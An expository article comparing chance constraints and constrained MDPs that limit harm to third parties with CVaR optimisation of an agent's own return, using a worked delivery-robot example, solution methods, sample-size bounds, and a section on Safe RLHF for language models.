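# Chance constraints on harm to others and CVaR of the agent's own return in safe control

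## The agent's return and the harm it does to others

Safe control is the branch of control engineering and machine learning for machines that can do damage, such as cars, drones, delivery robots or the software that runs a chemical plant. Sensors are noisy and people move unpredictably, so no designer can promise that such a machine will never cause an accident. The designer has to state which risks are acceptable and how large they can be. One common approach limits the probability or average amount of harm to other people, and lets the machine do its job as well as it can within that limit. Another makes the machine's own worst outcomes as good as possible, usually by maximising conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. Both are called safe control, but they concern different quantities, and a machine can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other.

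The *agent* is the controller that chooses the actions. The usual model of its situation is the Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. Over one run the agent collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their discounted sum is the *return*:

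G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

G is random because chance enters at every step, so two runs of the same policy seldom give the same total. Some authors use "return" only for the average of G. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) uses it for the random total, which is more convenient when the spread of outcomes matters.

*Harm*, H, is the injury or loss that the agent's actions impose on third parties over the same run. A third party is anyone affected other than the agent and its owner or user. For a delivery robot, this includes a pedestrian but not the customer waiting for the parcel. Like G, H is random, and a designer can build it up in the same way, from a second signal that records a cost at each step. Cost signals in the technical literature often mix harm to third parties with other losses. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence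 of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Papini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with constraints on both the safety of people on the street and wear on the engine. Engine wear is not part of H because the engine belongs to the owner.

Geibel and Wysotzki explain why risk should be kept separate from return with the example of a chemical plant that may explode if temperature or pressure rises too far. The return is the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to them to count an explosion as a deduction from the yield when human lives are at stake. They instead define risk as the probability of reaching an undesirable "error state".

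### One robot, five outcomes

Suppose a delivery robot follows a fixed policy, and each run ends in one of five ways. Return is measured in euros to the owner, and harm is measured in the days an injured stranger needs to recover. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Return G | Harm H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel on time, nobody hurt | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| Parcel on time, pedestrian knocked down | 1% | 10 | 40 |
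| Parcel late | 5% | 4 | 0 |
| Robot tips over and needs repair | 3% | −20 | 0 |
| Robot wrecked | 1% | −100 | 0 |

The *expectation*, or mean, is the sum of all values weighted by their probabilities. For the return it is 9.0 + 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.6 − 1.0 = 7.7 euros. For the harm it is 1% of 40, or 0.4 days.

A *quantile* marks a position in the distribution. Sort the returns from worst to best and count upwards until the running total of probability reaches some fraction α; the return at that point is the α-quantile, and in work on risk its name is *value-at-risk*, or VaR. As a formula, in the form that *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) uses for a payoff,

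VaR(G, α) = the smallest z for which P(G ≤ z) ≥ α.

At α = 5%, the VaR is 4 euros, because the wrecks account for 1%, the tip-overs bring the total to 4%, and the late parcels carry it past 5% to 9%. It would still be 4 euros if a wreck cost the owner 10,000 euros instead of 100, since VaR depends only on where the bad tail starts.

*Conditional value-at-risk* is the average over the whole of that tail, or

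CVaR(G, α) = (1/α) × the integral of VaR(G, u) for u from 0 to α.

The worst 5% of the robot's runs are the 1% that end in a wreck, the 3% that end in a repair, and one-fifth of the 5% in which the parcel is late. Their average return is (−1.0 − 0.6 + 0.04) / 0.05 = −31.2 euros. With a loss of 10,000 euros per wreck, it would drop to about −2,011 euros.

Only a fifth of the late parcels belong to the tail, so the CVaR should count only that fraction of their probability. People often describe CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or beyond the VaR, which is right for continuous distributions but can be badly wrong for discrete ones. Here it would include every late parcel and give −15.6. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn against this reading and show that one may have to split an outcome, counting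 only part of its probability. Lowering α moves the CVaR from the mean, 7.7 at α = 100%, to the worst case, −100 at 1% or below.

Higher harm is worse, so its tail holds the largest values. The worst 5% of runs by harm are the 1% in which a pedestrian is injured and spends 40 days in bed, plus another 4% without an injury, which gives a CVaR of 8 days. These are different runs from those in the tail of the return, since the robot still earns its full 10 euros when it injures a pedestrian.

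A fourth summary is the probability of crossing a threshold. In the table, the probability of any injury is 1%. A *chance constraint* requires that harm above a stated severity has probability at most δ, so this policy just passes if δ is 1% and fails if δ is 0.1%. It is easy to confuse α and δ because both are small percentages. The tail level α sets how much of the distribution is averaged, while δ limits the probability of harm above the stated severity. Conventions for α also vary. Sarykalin and colleagues work with losses and use α for the confidence level, so their 95% corresponds to the 5% used here.

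### Which quantity, which summary, which role

An optimiser cannot compare random quantities directly. *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Rockafellar, 2007) describes the basic step as condensing each one to a single number. Anyone who specifies a safe controller therefore makes three choices, which together form a grid: which quantity to control (G or H), how to summarise its distribution, and whether to optimise that summary or only keep it within a limit.

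| Summary | G maximised | G kept above a floor | H minimised | H kept below a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Minimum average return | Least average harm | Constrained Markov decision process |
| Quantile or threshold probability | Best quantile of return | Limit on the chance of a large own loss | Least chance of harm | Chance constraint |
| Average of the worst fraction | Own-return CVaR | Floor under the average of the worst returns | Mildest worst cases | CVaR limit on harm |

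A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, maximises the mean of G while holding the mean of an accumulated cost, here H, below a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the most popular formulations. Own-return CVaR, which maximises the CVaR of G, is at the opposite corner of the grid from the CMDP's constraint on H, so the two differ in all three respects. Own-return CVaR fills only one cell, whereas a CMDP fills two, one for the return and one for the harm, as does a chance-constrained problem with an ordinary objective.

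The three choices are independent, which matters when judging CVaR. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) maximises a robot's expected reward while limiting the CVaR, or tail average, of a separate safety cost. If that cost records injuries to bystanders, the limit protects them. Whom CVaR protects therefore depends on the quantity it summarises.

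How harm is summarized also matters. An expected harm of 0.4 days can mean a 1% chance of forty days in bed or a 40% chance of one day. A limit on the mean treats these alike, while a 1% limit on the chance of any injury allows only the first. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, compare the two kinds of constraint in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* and stress that they are not equivalent. Rockafellar criticizes both. He finds it "generally ridiculous" to require that a structure be safe on average, and he objects that a chance constraint does not distinguish an inconvenience from a disaster once the threshold is crossed. His objection to averages is weaker for harm. When an engineer averages a structure's performance over two storms, a surplus of strength in one can offset a shortfall in the other,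 but harm is never negative, so no run of the robot can cancel out an injury in another. His objection about severity applies fully, because the probability in the table would still be 1% if the injury were a death instead of forty days in bed. For this reason, Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but unsuitable where outcomes vary in severity.

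Rockafellar sees no difference in principle between maximising a quantity and limiting it. One can always turn the objective into another constraint by introducing an extra variable t, requiring the summary of G to be at least t, and maximising t. In practice, a fixed limit behaves differently from a goal. Once a policy meets the limit, further reductions in harm are not rewarded, and there may be no policy that meets the limit.

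### Factories, queues and portfolios

None of the three formalisms was originally developed to protect bystanders. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) addresses planning over time under uncertainty and illustrates its method with an industrial example. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) describes chance-constrained programming as a kind of programming that allows constraint violations up to specified probability limits.

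Kushwaha and colleagues credit the CMDP to Eitan Altman's 1999 book, which gave a unified treatment of a subject that was already decades old. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, investigated ways of solving such problems. His typical controller manages a queue or a network and has to keep delays and losses low while keeping throughput high.

CVaR came to control from finance. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999, later cited as 2000) gave a practical way to minimise the CVaR of a portfolio's losses and tried it on a mix of large American shares, government bonds and small-company shares. Insurers and others already had this tail average under names such as mean shortfall. An investor uses the method to guard against their own losses, which are the main losses to consider for a portfolio, but a robot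 on a pavement can also harm other people.

Majumdar and Pavone applied the financial theory to robots by imagining an agency that certifies them. Before a robot may operate, its owner must deposit enough money to cover the costs it might incur, and the size of the deposit measures the risk. The risk of injuring a pedestrian raises the deposit only if the owner would have to pay for the injury.

### What each formulation leaves out

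Own-return CVaR depends on the distribution of G and on nothing else. Let two policies have returns G and G′ with the same distribution, so that P(G ≤ z) = P(G′ ≤ z) for every z. Then:

1. VaR(G, u) = VaR(G′, u) for every u, because the definition of VaR uses only these probabilities.
2. CVaR(G, α) = CVaR(G′, α) for every α, because CVaR is the average of VaR(·, u) over u from 0 to α.

H appears in neither line. The two policies have the same own-return CVaR however much harm each does, unless the designer has included a penalty for harm in the rewards, and therefore in G.

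Suppose a second policy for the robot takes a short cut past a school gate. The share of runs that deliver on time but knock somebody down rises from 1% to 10%, and the share that deliver on time without injury falls from 90% to 81%. The robot still earns 10 euros in 91% of its runs, and the other outcomes are unchanged. The CVaR at 5% is therefore −31.2 on both routes, but expected harm rises from 0.4 days to 4 days. If the short cut also saves one cent of electricity on every run, its CVaR is one cent higher, and an agent that maximises the CVaR of its own return will drive past the school.

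The property in the proof is called *law invariance*, and Majumdar and Pavone include it among the axioms that any sensible measure of a robot's risk should satisfy. If one task costs 1 in sunshine and 10 in rain, another costs 10 in sunshine and 1 in rain, and both kinds of weather are equally likely, the certifying agency should ask for the same deposit for both. This is reasonable if the costs include everything that matters, and the proof counts against own-return CVaR only when they don't.

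Geibel and Wysotzki found much the same thing in a small simulated grid world. All policies there had the same worst-case return, and a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance of return than one that headed for the goal. Neither measure identified the dangerous policy. Geibel and Wysotzki did not examine CVaR, but it is also a function of the distribution of the return.

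A limit on harm, in turn, does not constrain the agent's own losses. Whether a policy meets the limit depends only on the distribution of H, so a policy that wrecks the robot on every run but harms no one satisfies it by the widest possible margin. The objective of a CMDP would reject such a policy for its low average return, but it does not account for how returns vary around that average. A CMDP would therefore rank the robot in the table equally with one that has the same distribution of harm but earns exactly 7.7 euros on every run, even though the owner of the first faces a 1% chance of losing it on each run and the owner of the second faces none. Own-return CVaR distinguishes the two, since it is −31.2 for the first and 7.7 for the second.

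## Limiting harm to others with chance constraints and constrained decision processes

A controller that limits harm to others still seeks the highest expected return, but it may choose only among policies that keep H within a limit. With a chance constraint, the problem is

maximise E[G] over all policies, subject to P(H > h) ≤ δ,

where h is the severity threshold and δ the harm limit. With a CMDP, it is

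maximise E[G] over all policies, subject to E[H] ≤ d.

For the delivery robot, δ might be 0.1% and d might be 0.4 days. Because harm is never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(H ≥ h) ≤ E[H]/h, so a policy whose expected harm is at most δ × h meets the chance constraint. But a policy that meets the chance constraint can still have arbitrarily large expected harm if its rare bad runs are bad enough.

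### Turning a probability into an expected cost

When harm is a yes-or-no event, such as hitting somebody, the chance constraint is itself a CMDP. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, show this for an agent that has to stay out of a known set of unsafe states:

1. Make the unsafe region absorbing, so that an agent that enters it stays there for the rest of the run and earns nothing more.
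2. Divide the region into an entrance state, which the agent passes through exactly once, and a final state, where it remains.
3. Charge a cost of 1 in the entrance state and 0 everywhere else.
4. Add up the costs of a run. The total is 1 if the agent ever entered the region and 0 if it did not.
5. Take the expectation. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean p, so the expected total cost is the probability of ever entering.

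The entrance state ensures that the agent incurs a cost of 1 only once. If it incurred that cost at every step in the unsafe region, 50 steps there would add up to 50, and the expected cost would measure time spent in the region. With a single cost of 1, the expected cost equals the probability of entering the region, so "probability at most δ" becomes "expected cost at most δ", and any method for CMDPs applies.

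Discounting the cost weakens the limit on later harm. Wagener and colleagues discount the cost like the reward, so entering an unsafe state at step t counts only as γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds less than 0.007 to the total, and a limit of 0.1% on that total would permit a 15% chance of a collision at that step. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) leaves the discount out of its chance constraint because, in engineering, future threats often matter as much as present ones.

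If harm builds up over a run, the robot's current position doesn't show whether the total has passed h. Chow and colleagues therefore add a running total to the state. The designer can then assign a cost of 1 when the total first crosses h, which again gives an expected cost, but over a much larger set of states.

### Solving for the policy

If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the number of states is moderate, linear programming gives an exact answer. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the method, which replaces the policy by a table of frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s:

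x(s, a) = the sum over t of γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

If r(s, a) and c(s, a) are the reward and the harm of one step, then E[G] = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and E[H] = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a). Both are linear in x, and so is the condition E[H] ≤ d. The frequencies must also be ones that some policy could produce, so visits to each state have to balance arrivals:

Σₐ x(s, a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). A standard solver finds the best non-negative x. The policy then takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for that state.

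For larger problems, or when the agent has to learn from experience, most methods use the Lagrangian. It moves the limit into the objective at a price λ ≥ 0:

L = E[G] − λ(E[H] − d).

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary decision problem in which each step earns r − λc. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (E[H] − d)).

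While the policy breaks the limit, λ rises and the penalty for harm grows. When harm is below the limit, λ falls, and it drops to zero if the limit makes no difference to the best policy. If the process converges, λ settles at the implied price of harm, which is the return the owner would gain per unit of extra harm allowed if the limit were loosened slightly. If the delivery robot's multiplier settles at 30 euros per day of injury, raising the limit from 0.40 to 0.41 days would earn the owner about 30 cents more per run. Nobody chooses this price directly. It depends on the limit, the task and the available policies, so the same limit can imply 30 euros a day in one town and 3,000 in another.

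The weak point of CMDP algorithms is convergence. Wagener and colleagues observe that these algorithms are numerically less stable than ordinary reinforcement learning and that many provide no safety while the agent is still learning. Their algorithm, SAILR, compares each action the agent proposes with what a cautious backup policy would do. If the proposed action is too much more dangerous, the backup policy takes over and the learner receives a penalty of 1. The final policy is then about as safe as the backup policy, up to an error that depends on how well the learner solved its modified task. The method loses return if the best policy passes through situations where the backup policy would take over. Chow and colleagues prove that their Lagrangian methods converge, but only to locally optimal policies, and only if some policy stays strictly below the limit.

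### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Each policy is a point on a chart with expected harm on the horizontal axis and expected return on the vertical axis. If the agent picks one of two policies at random at the start of each run, the resulting point lies on the straight line between their points. With finitely many states and actions, the attainable points therefore fill a convex polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. The limit d is a vertical line through this polygon. The best permitted point is usually where that line meets the polygon's upper edge, which is seldom exactly at a corner.

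Between corners, the best policy is a mixture of one policy that does slightly too much harm and another that is more cautious than the limit requires. An agent that could not randomise would always have to use a cautious policy and leave part of the limit unused. Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomisation in connection with several constraints, but it can be needed with only one. In that case there is always a best policy that randomises in at most one state, so randomisation need not affect much of the agent's behaviour.

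The same picture explains some of the instability. The slope of the edge is the value of λ at which the policies at its two ends have the same penalised return. The harmful policy is better if λ is slightly lower, and the cautious one is better if λ is slightly higher, so a learner that always adopts the best policy for the current λ will swing between them.

### Severity beyond the threshold

Majumdar and Pavone's objection that chance constraints ignore severity can have extreme consequences. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers, here A and B, that face the same three disturbances:

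| Disturbance | Probability | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 40% | 2 | 1.99 |
| Third | 20% | 3 | 10,000,000,000 |

At the 30% level, the VaR of the cost is 2 for A and 1.99 for B. A robot that minimises VaR will therefore choose B and accept a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion. The CVaR at the same level is about 2.7 for A and 6.7 billion for B, so a robot that minimises CVaR will make the sensible choice, A. A chance constraint can go wrong in the same way as VaR. With h = 1.995 and δ = 30%, controller A violates the constraint because its cost exceeds h in 60% of cases, while B satisfies it.

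The problem also arises within a single run. Once the harm exceeds h, the run counts as a violation, and further harm cannot raise P(H > h). The constraint therefore gives a robot that has seriously injured one pedestrian no reason to avoid injuring a second. Since a CMDP can have any number of costs, designers can add limits at higher thresholds, for example 1% for any injury and 0.01% for injuries that take more than a month to heal. This reduces the problem, but it remains for harm above the highest threshold.

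### Trading small harms for catastrophes

A limit on expected harm weights each harm by its severity, which lets the agent trade one kind of harm for another. Suppose the limit is 0.4 days per run, and the designer counts a bruise as one day and a death as 10,000 days. A policy that bruises someone in 30% of runs and kills someone in one run in 100,000 has an expected harm of 0.3 + 0.1 days, exactly at the limit. The owner then fits a soft bumper, which halves the number of bruises and lowers the expected harm by 0.15 days. If driving faster raises the agent's return, it will speed up until the chance of a death reaches 2.5 in 100,000, which brings the expected harm back to the limit.

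Markov's inequality still caps the chance of a death at 0.4/10,000, or 4 in 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on the number of runs and on whether the people who set the limit in days of recovery considered deaths.

### Certain harm in a rare branch

Both limits average over all possible runs, as assessed before the run begins. Suppose that one run in 1,000 takes the robot into a street festival, where it can either wait for an hour or push through the crowd and certainly injure somebody. If it always pushes through and is harmless everywhere else, its probability of harm is 0.001 × 1 = 0.1%. A limit of δ = 0.1% permits this policy, even though the people at the festival face a robot that is certain to injure someone there.

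*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) illustrates the same effect with a lottery. A person wants to limit the long-run share of time spent broke to 30% on average. If the chance of winning is below one in eleven, the optimal plan is to squander the money after a win, because a win is so unlikely that what happens afterwards hardly affects the average.

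An averaged limit can also be too strict. Chong and colleagues analyse a 1996 example by Moshe Haviv in which the agent may spend at most 12.5% of the time in bad states on average. Half the time, chance sends the agent to a part of the system where it spends 20% of the time in bad states whatever it does. The other half of the time, it can choose between an option with a reward of 10 per step and one with a reward of 20 per step that spends 10% of the time in bad states. The second option is within the 12.5% limit on its own, but the agent may not take it because the overall average would be (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%. The 20% in the part of the system it didn't enter still counts towards the average, so the agent is allowed only 5% where it is.

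Haviv's remedy was to require the limit to hold on every path with probability one. This rules out squandering after a lottery win, but it leaves no permissible policy in his own example, because the unlucky half breaks the limit under any policy. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only the consequences of decisions the agent makes, so that the unlucky half does not count. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) resolves Haviv's example by changing the risk constraint so that a policy optimal at the start stays optimal later.

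Another approach applies the chance constraint at each state. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, define the safety of a state as the probability of staying safe throughout a window of future steps, and aim to keep it at 1 − α or above, where their α is a harm limit. At the festival, this would rule out pushing through the crowd, however rarely the robot reaches it. But their controller enforces a weaker rule, which allows some risk while safety is above the target and requires recovery when it falls below. On two real robot-arm tasks, the controller reduced safety violations by 65% and raised the success rate by 30% compared with existing methods. Even with a limit at every state, small permitted risks add up over steps and trips.

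### How many harmless runs establish a limit

Unless the designer has a trustworthy model of the world, the evidence that a policy meets its limit has to come from trials. Suppose that the true probability of harm is p and that runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

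because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. To show that harm has probability at most 0.1%, the tester therefore needs about 3,000 harmless runs. If one run causes an injury, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the number of runs needed rises to more than 4,700.

A policy that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true probability of harm is 0.05%, half the permitted value, it completes 3,000 runs without harm only 22% of the time. The runs must also resemble the conditions of use, since 3,000 quiet suburban trips are no evidence about a city centre. They must all test the final policy, since a software update may invalidate the earlier results.

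Learning under a strict limit is harder still, because the agent must re-estimate the probability of harm, p, after every policy change. Tangri and Calliess (2026) calculate in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that the relative variance of this estimate scales as 1/(pN) for N runs when each run is recorded only as harmful or harmless. With p = 0.1% and batches of 1,000 runs, about 37% of batches contain no harmful run and therefore no information about how to avoid one.

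### Certificates that reuse the data

One way to save trials is to learn how the world responds to single actions and compute the probability of harm from that. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, start each run with a budget equal to the severity threshold h and subtract the cost of every step. Let q(s, b, t) be the probability of eventually overspending, given that the agent is in state s at step t with b left in the budget. Then

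q(s, b, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′, b − cost, t + 1),

where a is the action the policy takes, the cost is the discounted cost of that step and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the end of the run, q is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. Working backwards from there gives the violation probability at the start.

The method rounds budgets down and costs up, so rounding can only make it overestimate the danger. The transition probabilities are unknown, so the method samples each action in each state n times and, at every step of the recursion, uses the most dangerous probabilities compatible with those samples. The resulting upper bound on the danger is the certificate. The designer can use the same samples to evaluate every candidate policy. If no policy passes, the algorithm returns "UNRESOLVED".

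Lu and Yi tested this on a simulated electricity grid with 14 nodes and one battery, where the cost was the overloading of transmission lines and δ was 15%. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best permissible policy in all 60. They also tried limiting the expected overload to δ × h, which guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality. This method needed far more data, returning no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. With perfect knowledge of the grid, its return would be 4.455, only about 0.2% below the 4.464 possible under the chance constraint.

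A limit of δ = 15% is very loose for injuries to people. The number of samples needed to certify safety grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the margin by which a policy stays inside the limit. Tightening δ to 0.1% and shrinking the margin in proportion would multiply the 1/ρ² factor by 22,500. The guarantee also assumes that each action has only a few possible next states and that a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may be very hard.

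Lu and Yi also give a version that needs no model of transitions and checks the finished policy on 2 ln(2m/ζ)/ρ² fresh runs, where m is the number of constraints, ζ the tolerated chance of error and ρ the margin. For one constraint at δ = 0.1%, with a 5% chance of error and a margin of half the limit, this is about 30 million runs. Much of the difference from the simple test's 3,000 comes from using a general-purpose bound that ignores how rare violations are. The rest comes from an added guarantee that a policy at half the limit will almost certainly pass.

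### Bounds from the mean and the variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid counting rare events. Their method, Canary, estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the total cost and applies Cantelli's inequality, which holds for every distribution with those two values:

P(H ≥ h) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (h − μ)²), for μ < h.

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ gives h − μ ≥ σ√(1/δ − 1). At δ = 2%, the mean has to be 7 standard deviations below the threshold, and at 0.1% nearly 32. If the distribution were normal, about 2 would be enough at δ = 2%, but assuming normality can be dangerous. In one of their tasks, the mean was typically about 6 standard deviations below the threshold. A normal distribution predicts roughly one violation in a billion runs at that distance, but the actual rate was about two million times higher.

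The experiments compared Canary with established methods on three simulated tasks at a limit of 2%, repeating the training 30 times for each. In EcoAnt, a walking robot has limited battery power. In PointGoal, a robot has to avoid hazardous areas, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. In the table, CPO limits the share of violating runs directly, and CVaR-CPO limits the CVaR of the cost.

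| Task | Method | Violation probability | Trainings within the limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
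| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

On every task, Canary stayed within the limit at least as often as the other two methods, but its return was lower than theirs. On PointGoal, CVaR-CPO stayed within the limit just as often as Canary, with a 60% higher return. On EcoAnt, Canary's violation rate was a tenth of what the limit allowed, and this extra caution lowered its return considerably.

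It is doubtful whether much of this carries over to harm to other people. The cost in EcoAnt is the robot's own battery use, which accrues at every step. Canary's stability depends on such frequent costs, because its relative variance scales as 1/(fN), where f is the share of runs with any cost. Almost no runs injure a bystander. If one run in 1,000 does, f is 0.1%, and the mean and variance of the harm are as hard to estimate as the probability of injury. A designer could use a more frequent signal, such as how close the robot passes to people, but the guarantee would then apply to closeness rather than injury.

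### Safe RLHF

Constrained decision processes are also used to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is then trained to score highly. One score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response as safe or unsafe based on 14 categories of harm. Dai and colleagues used these judgements to train a reward model and a cost model, whose output is meant to be positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones.

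Dai and colleagues wanted to require a cost of at most zero for every response. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin, and solved the problem with a Lagrange multiplier. Three rounds of training, starting from the small open model Alpaca-7B, reduced the share of harmful responses on their test prompts from 53.08% to 2.45%, as judged by crowdworkers, who also rated the final model as more helpful. They also tried replacing the multiplier, which changes during training, with seven fixed penalties for harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high penalties improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and the middle values, 1 and 2, still did worse than Safe RLHF.

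The limit applies to the cost model's estimate of harm. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe, so some harmful responses count as harmless during training.

Averaging also causes more trouble in Safe RLHF than for the delivery robot, because a safe response has a negative cost and can offset an unsafe one, whereas the robot's harmless trips cannot cancel out an injury. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its experiments with Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training. The paper's alternative counts every negative cost as zero and requires the average of the resulting costs to be zero, which is possible only if practically no response is unsafe. With this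 method, only a few responses per batch were still unsafe.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address a different problem: the average cost may look acceptable only because of luck in the training sample. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a pessimistic constraint on the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then tests the model on prompts held back from training and returns it only if a high-confidence upper bound on the average cost meets the limit. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model. In tests on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, HC-RLHF produced safe models with high probability. The confidence level applies to how often the procedure would approve a model whose average cost is too high, not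 to the probability that a given response is harmful. A model with an acceptable average cost can still occasionally give very harmful answers.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses the rare answers directly by requiring that the new model be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of cost. This property, first-order stochastic dominance, prevents the new model from reducing mild harms by increasing severe ones. But the standard is relative, so a new model can meet it and still be harmful if the reference model is harmful.

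Other successors change how developers train or run the model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes the memory and computation that Safe RLHF needs for its reward model, cost model and language model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the changing one that Dai and colleagues preferred, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also process images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates its answer.

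## Maximising the CVaR of the agent's own return

The quantile definition of CVaR is awkward to optimise, because the algorithm would have to locate the tail before averaging over it, and the tail moves whenever the policy changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio method avoids this with a second formula, which for returns reads

CVaR(G, α) = max over c of { c − E[max(c − G, 0)] / α }.

The number c is a trial threshold. The term max(c − G, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which a run's return G is below c, and it is zero if the return is above c. E denotes the average over all runs, and dividing by α averages the total shortfall over only the number of runs in the worst fraction α.

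For the delivery robot with α = 5% and c = 4, a wreck falls 104 euros short of c and a tip-over falls 24 euros short. The average shortfall over all runs is 1.04 + 0.72 = 1.76 euros, and 4 − 1.76/0.05 = −31.2, the CVaR found earlier. Setting c to 10 or to −20 gives only −36. Raising c by one euro adds one euro through the first term and subtracts P(G < c)/α euros through the second, so the result increases until the share of runs below c reaches α. The best c is therefore the VaR, as Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*. The formula also counts only the fifth of the late parcels that belongs in the worst 5%, without splitting them by hand.

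*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) places CVaR in a family of measures that differ in how they value results above and below the threshold c. CVaR at 5% gives each euro below c a weight of 20 and each euro above it a weight of zero.

### An adversary with a limited budget

CVaR also has a dual form. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes before the robot sets out, multiplying each by any factor ξ between 0 and 1/α, provided that they still add up to 100%. CVaR is the lowest mean return the adversary can bring about:

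CVaR(G, α) = min over ξ of E[ξG], with 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

At α = 5%, the adversary can multiply each probability by at most 20. It raises the probability of a wreck from 1% to 20% and of a tip-over from 3% to 60%, and assigns the remaining 20% to late parcels. The mean return is then −20 − 12 + 0.8 = −31.2 euros.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to decisions over time. At every step, an adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any run may not exceed 1/α. If this budget is 20, the adversary can make one gust of wind 20 times as likely, or each of ten unlucky events in a row about 1.35 times as likely. Maximising CVaR therefore also protects the agent's average return against errors in the designer's model that fit within the budget. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining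 Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of protection to train simulated robots, maximising average return while keeping the CVaR of the return above a floor. The resulting policies held up better than those of competing methods when the robots' dynamics or sensor readings were disturbed.

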